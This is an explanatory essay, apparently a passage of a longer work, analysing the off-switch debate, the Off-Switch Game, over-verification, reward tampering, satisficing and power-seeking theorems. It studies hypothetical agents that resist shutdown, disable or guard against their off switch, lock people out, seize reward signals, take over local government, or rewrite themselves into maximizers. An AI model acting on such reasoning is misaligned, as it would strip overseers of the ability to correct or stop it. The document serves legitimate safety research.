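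Facebook could do that because its ranking software couldn't prevent the change, but the coffee argument suggests that a more capable agent might resist. If there is a 0.02 chance that someone will rewrite the robot's goal halfway to the café, and a robot with the new goal would not bring the coffee, then blocking the rewrite improves its chance of success exactly as much as blocking the off switch. LeCun's plan to update the objective whenever problems appear therefore depends on people being able to change it, which a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent. Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, worried similarly in the thread that future systems might be able to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives for them.

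Penalties can also fail because they don't cover every harmful action. Russell discusses a proposal by the logician Moshe Vardi to give the robot the goal of fetching the coffee *while not disabling its off switch*. The robot could comply and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas, or zap anyone who came near. Russell compares this to tax law, in which legislators have failed to close every loophole despite thousands of years of trying. In the toy problem, suppose k is as large as 1,000 for pressing the button, but the robot can also lock the person in the kitchen, which nobody thought to penalize. The robot locks the kitchen door and still gains 0.02.

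LeCun's answer is still a good one where mistakes do little harm and designers can try again. Russell describes a passenger who asks a self-driving car for the fastest possible trip to the airport, and has to add a speed limit, then a rule against swerving, and so on until the car drives roughly as a skilled person would. He accepts that engineers can find most such faults in simulators and over millions of miles of test driving. He is concerned about machines that affect the whole world, for which there are no simulators and no second attempts. The remaining disagreement was largely about how often designers would get such a machine wrong with no chance to correct it. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not.

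None of them asked the more useful question of how probable it is, for a given environment and a realistic range of objectives, that the best plan includes disabling the switch. Russell described one environment and one objective for which attacking the person is optimal, but a single example can't show how common such cases are. LeCun expected designers to choose other objectives but didn't say how many of those would also reward resistance.

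That plan is optimal in the toy problem, but a robot that learns by trial and error may settle on a different one. If it made ten trips without pressing the button, there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody would interrupt any of them, in which case it would learn nothing about the value of pressing. LeCun came close to this point in 2019 when he said that AI systems at the time learned in advance and then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. That was a fair description of most of them, but Thornley describes companies that have since been trying to build agents that understand the wider world and act in it to pursue goals. A later section covers shutdown experiments with language models.

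### What the instruction asks for

People who ask for coffee don't mean that it matters more than everything else. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a blog post written in response to the debate in October 2019, lists some details the request leaves out: whose coffee to bring, how much, whether to bring it dry or in water, whether to freeze it to prevent spills, and whether a downloaded picture of a cup would do. The post describes two machines that could handle the request. A "Javan Roomba" is a small robot with a cup holder, whose programmers have settled all these questions in advance. It might spill hot coffee on someone's ankle, but it can't plot against anyone. A "Promethean Servant" has no special knowledge of coffee and has to work out the answers from a general understanding of language and the physical world.

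According to the post, Russell's example is persuasive because it mixes these up. In the toy problem, "switch off the human" is only the label on a button, and the agent understands it no better than the Roomba would. Readers, however, imagine the Servant, which understands English and kills anyway. The post's best case for LeCun is that if the Servant can work out that the coffee should not arrive frozen, it should also get the far more obvious question about killing people right. It may be hard to build a generally intelligent machine without also getting some safeguards, because the abilities that let it understand a request also let it understand the request's limits.

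This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that misunderstands its orders, but the robot in the toy problem understands them. It may know that the person would object, but the objection doesn't affect its score. A commenter on *Fetch The Coffee!* adds that the Servant's real objective is something like satisfying requests, rather than coffee, and that it could behave impeccably about coffee while breeding beings who make very easy requests. How far the free safeguards go depends on whether the machine uses its understanding of what people want to choose its goal, or only to predict what they will do.

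Russell agrees that the literal reading is wrong. In *Human Compatible*, a woman at a desert petrol station sends her robot for coffee. The station has none, so the robot goes to a town 200 miles away and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee. A better robot would treat the request as evidence about her preferences. The request suggests that she would like coffee, all else being equal, and that she believes there is some nearby at a reasonable price. If the nearest cup is 200 miles away or costs 22 dollars, the robot should go back and tell her.

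### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) turns this idea into a formal model. A robot tries to maximize a particular person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It has a plan that is worth U to her, and U may be negative. The robot can carry out the plan immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

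If she always chooses correctly, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. This can never be less than zero, and it is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Her decision tells the robot something it didn't know, and free information never makes a decision worse on average.

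In Russell's example, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot waits for her decision, there is a 40 per cent chance that she will cancel the plan, which is worth 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she will approve it, which is worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 18 on average, which gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch working.

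The robot's best choice depends on why the person switches it off with probability 0.02. In the toy problem she does so at random, and the only loss is the coffee. Suppose instead the robot believes that 1 trip in 100 would do some harm h that it can't see, such as knocking over a child behind it. The person always stops it on those trips, and also stops it by mistake on another 1 in 100. Leaving her in control is still worth 0.98, but disabling her is now worth 0.99 − 0.01h, so the robot leaves her alone if h is greater than 1, the value of one cup of coffee.

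If the robot becomes more confident and thinks only 1 trip in 1,000 is harmful, while she still stops 2 in 100, it will think 19 of every 20 interruptions are mistakes. It will then leave her alone only if h is greater than 19.

### How the incentive weakens with certainty

The hotel example shows the same effect. The first row below uses Russell's figures, and the others narrow the range of possible values around the same average of 10. The last column gives the error rate above which the robot would rather book the hotel without asking, assuming the owner is equally likely to make the wrong choice whatever is at stake.

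| Robot's belief about the booking | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −20 to +40 | 10 | 13.3 | 20% |
| −5 to +25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| 0 to +20 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row the robot is sure that the booking will do no harm. It has nothing to learn from her, so it goes ahead if there is even a tiny chance that she will cancel by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot is completely certain of a person's preferences, waiting is optimal only if that person is perfectly rational.

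They also give an exact condition for a person whose mistakes are more likely when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², it strictly prefers to wait when

(|μ| / σ²) × Pr(C) < E[π′]

Pr(C) is the probability that she will overrule the robot's best guess. E[π′] is the average rate at which her willingness to let the plan go ahead rises with its value to her. As the robot grows more certain, σ² shrinks and the left side grows, unless she almost never overrules it. If her choices did not depend on U, the right side would be zero and the robot would have no reason to wait. Bell curves and simple error rates are usually unrealistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and irrationality. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

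Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. But a robot with a mistaken objective may be just as confident, and it will treat the adults who try to stop it much as the car treats the toddler.

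In the same paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. A coffee robot that asked for approval at every step would rarely give anyone a reason to switch it off, but the delays would let the coffee go cold.

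Uncertainty also tends to disappear as the robot learns. Russell thinks this is harmless if the robot converges on the person's true preferences, because she would then never want to switch it off, but dangerous if the robot ruled those preferences out from the start. In his example, a robot is sure that a woman values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she values it at 12. The more it watches her, the more certain it becomes that the value is 25 cents, and eventually it stops asking her. His remedy is for the robot to give every possible preference some probability, including ones its designers haven't thought of, though in 2019 he knew of no working system that did so.

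The game also covers only a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable its switch, learn what she wants from those sources, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

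## Making exactly one million paperclips: checking and guarding a finished result

LeCun's first and simplest objection to the coffee robot was that once it has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and its owner can turn it off. The objection appears in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, a French website's copy of the 2019 exchange. If he is right, the danger in a small errand ends when the robot finishes it.

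LeCun is right about Russell's toy problem. The robot gets its reward on delivery and values nothing afterwards, so it would then gain nothing by disabling anyone. But that robot knows for certain that it has delivered coffee, while a real robot has only a camera image of brown liquid in a cup. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cup contains tea, and that the robot would discover this and fetch coffee if its owner left it running. If the owner switches it off halfway to the café, it fails to deliver a whole cup of coffee. After delivery, the expected loss is only a thousandth of a cup, which gives the robot far less reason to resist, but still some.

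### Doubts about a finished batch

Bostrom's imagined agent with an order for 32 paperclips is in the same position. It tests whether they meet all the specifications, corrects any that don't, and then runs more batches of tests. Each batch is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as it gives up nothing it values by doing so and no other action has a higher expected utility.

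In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an agent told to make a million paperclips considers that it might have miscounted them, hallucinated making them, or falsely remembered making them. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes Bostrom's reasoning that, by Cromwell's rule, a sensible agent never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, so it should go on making paperclips to reduce that probability. Bostrom also imagines the agent building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

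Making extra paperclips helps only if the order is for *at least* a million. Spares then make up for any that are defective or miscounted, much as extra water makes up for a leak in the cauldron. If the order is for *exactly* a million, one paperclip too many is as bad as one too few, so the agent can't use spares as insurance and has to rely more on checking how many it has made.

The IEET commentary expresses uncertainty about this argument because Bostrom seems to treat the risks as significant however far-fetched the possibilities are. That complaint is reasonable, since some of these possibilities are irrelevant because the agent could do nothing about them even if they were true.

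### What a check is worth

Another of Bostrom's footnotes gives the standard measure of the value of information. It is the expected value of the best decisions an agent can make with the information, minus the expected value of the best decisions it can make without it. Once the paperclips are finished, the only decision left is whether to leave the batch alone or repair it. If a check never raises a false alarm, then

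value of a check = P(it finds an error) × P(the repair works)

Suppose, for illustration, that a recount finds an error one time in ten thousand and that the agent can always correct it. The recount then raises the agent's chance of success by 0.0001. If the repair works only half the time, the gain is 0.00005, and if the agent has already scrapped its machines and used up its wire, the gain is zero. An agent that still has doubts therefore has a reason to save its wire and to keep the factory and itself in working order, even though it has probably finished the job.

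Suppose each recount catches nine in ten of the errors that remain. The first recount adds 0.0001 to the probability of success, the second adds 0.00001, and the third adds 0.000001. Even an endless series of recounts would add only about 0.00011, or one chance in 9,000, because that was the chance of an error to begin with. The first recount provides nine-tenths of that gain. A maximizer with nothing else to do still prefers the hundredth recount to halting, because it adds a tiny amount to the probability of success. This is over-verification, which means using more and more resources to keep checking that a finished task has succeeded.

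False alarms can make a single check worthless and so lead the agent to check more. Suppose each recount also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting an error in a correct batch, and that "repairing" a correct batch ruins it. About ten of every eleven alarms will then be false. The agent does better to ignore a single alarm, so a single recount can't change its decision and has no value. Two recounts together do have value, because if their mistakes are independent, two alarms in a row are right about 90 times out of 91, and the agent should act on them.

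By the same reasoning, the most extreme doubts give the agent no reason to recount. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligent agent may think it quite likely that it is living in a computer simulation. If it is, and its goal concerns paperclips in the real world, no recount inside the simulation will produce one. The agent keeps working because of doubts about faults it could both find and fix, such as a badly adjusted gauge or a corrupted record. Recounting with the same faulty gauge would repeat the mistake, so the agent demands resources for new and independent instruments. The huge computer is worth building only if it might identify a failure that the agent could then repair.

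### Checking and guarding

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. They argue that the superintelligence could still spend extra energy making sure the car was red, and could build defences around the car so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

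The agent checks that the car is red because it might be wrong about the car's present colour, and it guards the car with defences because the colour might change later. Someone with a receipt for delivered goods may still wonder whether the right goods arrived, but has no reason to guard them if the contract ended on delivery.

If the car must stay red for ever, no fixed defence is good enough. Suppose a guard keeps the chance that someone repaints the car down to 1 per cent a year. The car then has a 37 per cent chance of staying red for a century, about one chance in 23,000 of staying red for a thousand years, and zero chance of staying red for ever. Any constant yearly risk, however small, also makes the chance of staying red for ever zero, so the agent has to keep reducing the risk. If it halves the risk every year, starting at 1 per cent, the car has about a 98 per cent chance of staying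 red for ever.

Because the goal is all-or-nothing, an agent that couldn't keep improving its defences would score zero whatever it did, so it would have no reason to guard the car. If the designers instead gave the agent a point for every year the car was red, even a weak agent would have a reason to guard it.

The threats to guard against also become more remote. Yudkowsky and Soares mention aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. Bostrom concludes that even an impatient agent, one that values the distant future less, would keep preparing for it if its resources could grow only as fast as the speed of light allows. Resources it obtains in the far future are worth little to it now, but so is whatever it must give up then to obtain them, because the same discount applies to both.

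### How the wording changes the incentive

Whether an agent gains anything by continuing after apparent success depends on details that an ordinary request leaves out.

| Order | Gain from further checks | Gain from guarding |
|---|---|---|
| Make a million paperclips once, at any time | Some, for as long as the agent could repair a bad batch | None for the paperclips, which count even if someone melts them later; some for the means of repair |
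| Make them as soon as possible | Some, but less the later the repair would come | As above, but shrinking with time |
| Have them ready at midnight | Some, until it is too late for a repair | Some until midnight, then none |
| Keep a million in existence for ever | Some, without end | Some, without end |
| Make a million every year | Some, until it is too late to repair that year's batch | Little for finished paperclips; a great deal for the factory |

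LeCun was probably thinking of something like the first row, since a cup of coffee stays delivered once someone has received it. He is right that the robot has no reason to guard the coffee after that, but it may still have a reason to check it.

### As soon as possible

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He argues that it would be irrational for this agent to improve its own mind, develop advanced technology or hoard resources, because doing so would only delay the milk. He distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it makes sense to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with his own aims, but he is unlikely to try for it because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

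His argument works for the trip to the store, but nobody is waiting once the milk has arrived. The agent could then gather resources to confirm that it had delivered the milk, without delaying the delivery.

The strength of this reply depends on what "as soon as possible" means. Suppose the milk is worth 1 at the start and loses 0.01 for every minute of delay. The agent delivers it after 20 minutes, and there is one chance in 10,000 that the bottle contains cream. If a check would lead to a replacement at minute 50, the replacement would be worth 0.5, so the check is worth 0.00005. By minute 80 there is no longer time for another 20-minute trip before the milk becomes worthless, so the agent has no reason to check again. If the milk instead loses 1 per cent of its remaining value every minute, the agent still has a reason to hurry, but the value never reaches zero, so checking never becomes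 pointless.

Gathering resources can also help an agent finish sooner. A factory with one machine that makes 1,000 paperclips a day would need 1,000 days to make a million. If it first spent ten days building nine more machines, it would finish on day 110. Telling an agent to finish "as soon as possible" discourages gathering resources only when gathering them takes more time than it saves, which is probably true of buying a quart of milk and false of many larger jobs.

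Gallow used the milk example to show that some goals give an agent no reason to hoard, not to suggest how to write safe instructions. Most of his paper concerns agents whose desires are unknown. For those agents, he finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, but no bias towards acquiring resources.

### Deadlines

A fixed deadline, such as ten minutes for the milk or midnight for the paperclips, is a more promising way to end the checking, because nothing the agent does afterwards can change the result. LeCun's claim then becomes true, though later than he said, because his robot has no reason to resist the off switch once the deadline has passed.

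Checking usually has to stop earlier than that. If the deadline is midnight, a recount takes three hours and a repair takes one, the agent gains nothing from a recount that starts after 8 pm. Short deadlines also discourage big projects. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that short time horizons make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the problem, and that goals that take few resources to achieve have the same effect.

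But Mickey's broom also had a deadline, and it still preferred to seize the town's water. A ten-minute limit seriously restricts a robot on wheels, but it may not stop a program that can copy itself to other computers in a few seconds.

A deadline can also make drastic plans more attractive, because the agent has no reason to care what happens afterwards. For example, the factory's agent might be able to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 by taking wire from every hospital in the city, knowing that the police would arrive in the morning. If its deadline were midnight, it could ignore the police, but it would have to consider them if it also had to make more paperclips the next day.

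The agent can't be perfectly certain that the deadline has passed, either, because its clock may be fast. If there is one chance in a billion that it is still only 8 pm, and a recount at that hour would be worth 0.0001 of a successful job, the recount is still worth a ten-trillionth of a successful job. This gain shrinks as the days go by and the necessary clock error becomes less plausible, but the deadline alone doesn't make it exactly zero. A tiny penalty for each check would outweigh it.

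Designers could also build the stopping point into the order. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests asking for ten paperclips and then nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The commenter argues that a machine unable to understand these conditions could not be expected to understand "make 10 paperclips" either. Such an order would rule out the worst kinds of checking, such as turning a city into computers, because they would disturb the world. But it leaves open when the "nothing" should begin, so the agent could continue any checks that disturbed nobody. The designers would also need to define "as usual", which leads back to the difficulties that Yudkowsky found with impact penalties.

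### The same job every year

Surprisingly, a goal that repeats forever can also discourage excessive checking. An agent that must make exactly a million paperclips every year could seize the world's computers to recount this year's batch, but people might fight back and stop next year's production. After thousands of recounts, a remaining miscount is probably much less likely than serious trouble from seizing the computers. An agent with only one batch to make has less to lose, because trouble after a successful delivery can't undo the success.

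This is a good argument against seizing the world to *recount* paperclips. But an agent with a repeated goal also has a reason to protect all its future production, which is worth far more to it than a recount.

Suppose each successful year is worth 1, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that people will close the factory for good. The agent can expect 49 more successful years. If it could halve the yearly risk by taking control of the local government, it could expect 99. This gain of 50 is far more than the 0.0001 a recount is worth. The agent would therefore attempt the takeover unless the chance that it would fail and lead people to close the factory at once was above about 50 per cent. The fear of a human reaction that prevented the excessive recounts is not nearly enough to prevent the takeover.

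The result changes if the order runs for only five years. The agent can then expect about 4.71 successful years without the takeover and 4.85 with it, so a 3 per cent chance of provoking immediate closure is enough to deter the agent. A repeated goal therefore seems much safer with a final date, because the agent has something to lose next year but doesn't have an endless future to protect.

If the task has no final date, the owner in LeCun's example can never safely turn the robot off, because there is always another year's batch to make and the robot can't make it while it is off.

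### Why people stop checking

People rarely count anything a thousand times, because other goals compete for their time, just as the goal of a clean floor competed for the broom's time. Someone who spends an hour checking that the front door is locked can't use that hour for work, friends or sleep.

The If Anyone Builds It page argues that this is not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but stops worrying about oxygen once there is plenty of it. People have many preferences like this, but others are harder to satisfy, such as the wish to make the world better. If an agent can fully satisfy every preference but one, that one can still absorb all its remaining resources. A goal that the agent is never certain it has achieved is enough to cause this. People usually run out of time before they run out of other things to do, but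 a program that can run many copies of itself might finish everything else first.

This reply works only if the other goals leave the spare resources free, and some goals don't. If an agent also values a forest at 0.01, it won't cut the forest down to power a recount worth 0.000001, even after it has finished everything else. A goal that gives weight to leaving things as they are is therefore a better safeguard than having many goals. Yudkowsky and Soares use chimpanzees as a warning. Many people care about chimpanzees, but people still destroy their habitat for land and wood, and they can take it without giving up any territory they already have.

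Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* remarks that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. Owners who see the bill will probably notice excessive checking long before it becomes dangerous. This protection lasts only while the owners pay for the electricity and can cut it off.

### Guarding a reward signal

So far the agent has known what its goal is and doubted only whether it has achieved it. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which software receives a numerical reward and learns to get as much of it as possible. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized agent that has to learn what its goal is from these rewards.

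Suppose a person sends the agent a large reward whenever it brings coffee. The agent could conclude that bringing coffee is what matters and the reward is only a sign of success, or that getting the reward sent is what matters and coffee is one way to do that. Every reward it has received fits both theories. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second theory, which gives the agent a reason to take control of how it gets its reward.

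An agent that values reward is in a worse position than one that has to keep a car red, because the person who sends the reward can also withhold it. LeCun's robot had to deliver coffee only once, but this agent can always receive more reward, so its goal resembles an order for paperclips every year, except that the order repeats every moment. The IEET commentary describes a similar case from *Superintelligence*, in which an AI seizes its own reward circuit and fixes the signal at full strength. It would then take control of all available resources to keep its reward as high as possible.

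In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. Their conclusion concerns hypothetical agents and depends on the assumptions in their paper. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning has already produced excellent results, including programs that beat people at chess and Go.

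Cohen and colleagues discuss, with reservations, a remedy called myopia, which makes the agent care only about near-term rewards. It works much like a deadline and has a similar weakness. A myopic agent gains nothing by protecting next year's reward, but it still has a reason to seize the reward signal if it can do so within the next minute.

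## Accepting any plan that is at least 95 per cent likely to work

Someone looking for a flat decides what rent and journey time they can accept, then takes the first flat they see that meets both limits, without viewing every flat in the city. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, called this satisficing. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947), which amended the economic theory of the time by denying that administrators maximize. In a 1956 paper, Simon extended the idea to living things in general. He thought they adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not usually "optimize".

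Satisficing means ending a search at the first option that is good enough. If one flat in twenty qualifies and they come up in random order, a satisficing flat hunter will view about 20 on average, whether the city has ten thousand flats or a million, while a maximizer would have to view them all.

Simon's rule needs a threshold for what counts as good enough and an order in which the agent encounters its options. Writers on AI safety adopted the threshold, hoping it would stop a machine from improving its plan endlessly. They often didn't specify the order, and this omission causes much of the trouble with satisficing machines.

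### A threshold on outcomes and a threshold on plans

Mickey's broom already has a threshold in its utility function, the 90 per cent mark, but it still floods the workshop to make reaching that mark more certain.

Arbital also considers a satisficing broom, which applies a threshold to its plans and accepts any plan π for which

E[U_cauldron | π] ≥ 0.95

A plan with a 0.97 chance of success and one with a 0.99999 chance both pass, and the broom doesn't rank one above the other. Since no plan can be better than acceptable, there is no longer an endless series of better plans. The broom can find a plan that is reasonably sure to work, carry it out and stop. Arbital tentatively accepts this as a proper task.

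A machine that accepts any plan with a good enough expected result also needs a cap on how much a single outcome can count. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer that values every paperclip equally and is content with an expected total of nine. A commenter pointed out that it would accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because that averages ten, even though it would almost certainly end up with none. If paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility, the gamble becomes practically worthless. An all-or-nothing goal already has such a cap, so for the broom a threshold of 0.95 means success 19 times in 20, at least by its own estimate.

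The satisficing broom stops because it chooses plans by a different rule from Mickey's original broom. Another commenter claimed that a satisficer is just a maximizer with a new utility function, worth 1 if the old score exceeds the target and 0 if it doesn't, but that describes the original broom.

Designers also have to decide when the agent should apply the threshold. If the broom judges its plan only once, at the start, it will ignore a leak that it notices later. If it keeps judging, seeing the leak will lower its estimate below 0.95 and it will go back to work, as most people would want. But designers shouldn't require it to keep the estimate above 0.95 forever. As a commenter on Armstrong's post explains, such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as its estimate was high enough, since the estimate can't fall if no new evidence arrives.

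### Choosing among plans that all pass

All five plans for the cauldron meet the 0.95 threshold, including plan E, in which the broom seizes the town's water. The broom's behavior therefore depends entirely on how it chooses among them.

| How the broom picks | What it carries out | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The first acceptable plan it finds | Plan A, if it considers simple plans first | A different search order may lead to plan E first |
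| An acceptable plan at random | Each plan one time in five | Plans D and E come up two times in five |
| The cheapest acceptable plan | Plan A | Somebody has to define the cost |
| The most probable plan | Plan E | The broom is a maximizer again |

Taking the first acceptable plan is closest to what Simon had in mind. It works well for people because they usually think of simple and familiar plans first. A program can consider its options in any order, so its designers would have to make it consider modest plans before drastic ones.

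The risk of choosing at random grows with the number of jobs. Over ten jobs, the broom has a 99.4 per cent chance of carrying out plan D or plan E at least once. The risk also depends on how the broom lists its options. If it counts 96 ways of seizing the town's water as separate plans, it has 100 acceptable plans and will seize the water 96 per cent of the time.

Choosing the plan that takes the least effort gives the best result here, but only because the harmful plans take the most effort. The broom would smash the neighbour's water tank if doing so would fill the cauldron with half a unit of effort.

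The threshold removes the broom's reason to go to extremes but, as Arbital acknowledges, does not rule them out. The satisficing broom could still meet its target by flooding the whole workshop, and it could go on to destroy the world after 1 pm, because the rule forbids neither excessive effort nor side effects.

A high threshold can bring back the reason to go to extremes. At 0.98 the broom can no longer use plan A, and at 0.9995 only plans D and E are left. An owner who allows no more than one failure in 2,000 jobs therefore unknowingly requires locked doors and a disabled stop switch. The rule is safe only if some modest plan meets the threshold, and the designers would have to know this before they set it.

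The designers could also add thresholds for other things they care about. For example, the broom's plan might need at least a 0.95 chance of filling the cauldron and at least a 0.999999 chance of hurting nobody, which could rule out locking people out of the building. But the designers would again have to list everything that matters. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that the things people value are so entangled that a plan meeting hundreds of thresholds would be unlikely to ruin whatever the designers had left off the list. That is plausible for things closely connected with the ones on the list, but it is not guaranteed.

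### Armstrong's argument

So far the broom has carried out its own plans, but it could also hand the job to a different kind of agent. Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximizer. He starts from an inequality:

E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

The inequality holds because a satisficer sometimes settles for less than the best available decision. So if a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer, which will use that strategy or find a better one. Rewriting its own code is easier than carrying out the strategy when the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong makes an exception for cases in which other agents would penalize a maximizer for being one. Otherwise, he concludes that satisficers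 are about as dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have found an exceptionally good way to ban such tricks.

In the cauldron example, this adds a sixth plan, M, in which the broom replaces its rule for choosing with "take the plan most likely to work". The new broom then picks plan E. Even if the rewrite has a 4 per cent chance of wrecking the broom, plan M passes the 95 per cent threshold because it works about 96 per cent of the time. A broom that picks at random now chooses a drastic plan half the time instead of two times in five.

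If a broom picks the plan that uses the fewest resources, its choice depends on which resources it counts. If it counts only the effort of the rewrite, plan M might use a tenth of a unit, less than carrying water would. If it also counts what the new broom will use, plan M uses more than 10,000 units, and the broom fills the cauldron itself.

Armstrong's inequality shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, but not that it would prefer to. A commenter asked why an agent would change if it already met the target as it was. The objection applies to the cauldron, where plan A meets the target without the agent rewriting itself, so the word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong there.

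Another commenter, BruceyB, replied with a case in which the satisficer has to change. Sally has a target of nine paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer, Sally knows that she would take the nine, because nine is enough. Her expected total is therefore

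½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, and her expected total would be

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

So the only way for her to meet her target is to become a maximizer before the coin toss.

Sally's trouble comes from judging each offer separately. If she could choose a strategy for the whole show at the start and stick to it, she would decide to refuse the first prize and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Her target is also as high as it can be, since no strategy averages more than nine. With a target of 8.5, she could have stayed as she was. A satisficer that plans ahead and has a target well below the best achievable result therefore has much less reason to change, although it still could.

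### Approving a method without excluding others

Suppose the satisficing broom evaluates its own way of choosing plans. This method gives a 0.97 chance of success, which is above the 95 per cent threshold, so the broom accepts it. Researchers call an agent that accepts its own method reflectively consistent. But the broom would also accept switching to maximizing, because that passes the threshold too. A reflectively stable agent would also reject the alternatives to its method, and the satisficer doesn't.

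A maximizer would refuse to become a satisficer. For a maximizing broom, becoming a satisficer that would settle for plan A would lower its chance of success from 0.99999 to 0.97. Changes therefore tend to turn satisficers into maximizers, rather than the reverse. If a satisficer has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a maximizer as its replacement each time it updates itself, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 100 updates.

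An agent forbidden to become a maximizer could still build one. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the more realistic danger. In the commenter's scenario, the satisficer builds a machine to gather resources, is satisfied with the result, and leaves the machine running unsupervised.

Forbidding the agent to build any maximizer would rule out too much. A program that finds the shortest route to the well is a kind of maximizer, and it is useful and harmless. In many steps of ordinary planning, taking the top-ranked option is also as easy as taking any good one. The designers would need a rule that allows the route finder, forbids the maximizing broom, and covers machines that nobody has thought of yet. The rule might be based on how much of the world a machine can affect.

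### Turner's theorem

A satisficer may also seek power without rewriting itself or building anything. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that many kinds of agent, including satisficers, tend to stay in operation and keep their options open, because more outcomes are possible for an agent that does.

Their satisficer has a finite list of options and a threshold t. It picks at random, with equal chances, among the options whose expected utility is at least t. The probability that its choice comes from a particular set X is therefore

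(number of acceptable options in X) / (number of acceptable options)

or zero if no option is acceptable.

Their small example uses the video game *Pac-Man*. The player can end the game in three ways: by dying to a nearby ghost, by reaching a cherry or by reaching an apple. Reaching either fruit requires staying alive. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. The satisficer's threshold is 3, so it rejects the outcome worth 0 and chooses between the other two at random, with equal probability.

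| Utility of dying | Number of orders | Satisficer's chance of surviving | Maximizer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the satisficer, two of the six utility functions favour survival, four favour neither and none favours death. For the maximizer, four favour survival and two favour death. (The paper's caption gives a figure of two-thirds in favour of survival for all the agents it compares, but its own numbers for the satisficer show one-third.)

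The theorem generalizes this. Call the smaller set of options A and the larger set B. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes that each turn A into a different part of B, without disturbing the other copies or changing the full list of options. In the example, A is death and B is the two fruits, so B contains two copies of A. Take any utility function and rearrange its values among the outcomes in every possible way. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many rearrangements make the satisficer more likely to choose from B than from A as do the opposite. In the example, two rearrangements favour the fruits and none favours death.

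The proof works because changing the agent's utilities can redirect it from one outcome to another, a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. They prove the same result for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, even one that always picks the worst.

Averaged over the six utility functions, the satisficer and the maximizer both survive two-thirds of the time. So would an agent that ignored its utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random, since it stays alive in two of them. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because at a threshold of 0 every outcome passes and all six utility functions favour survival.

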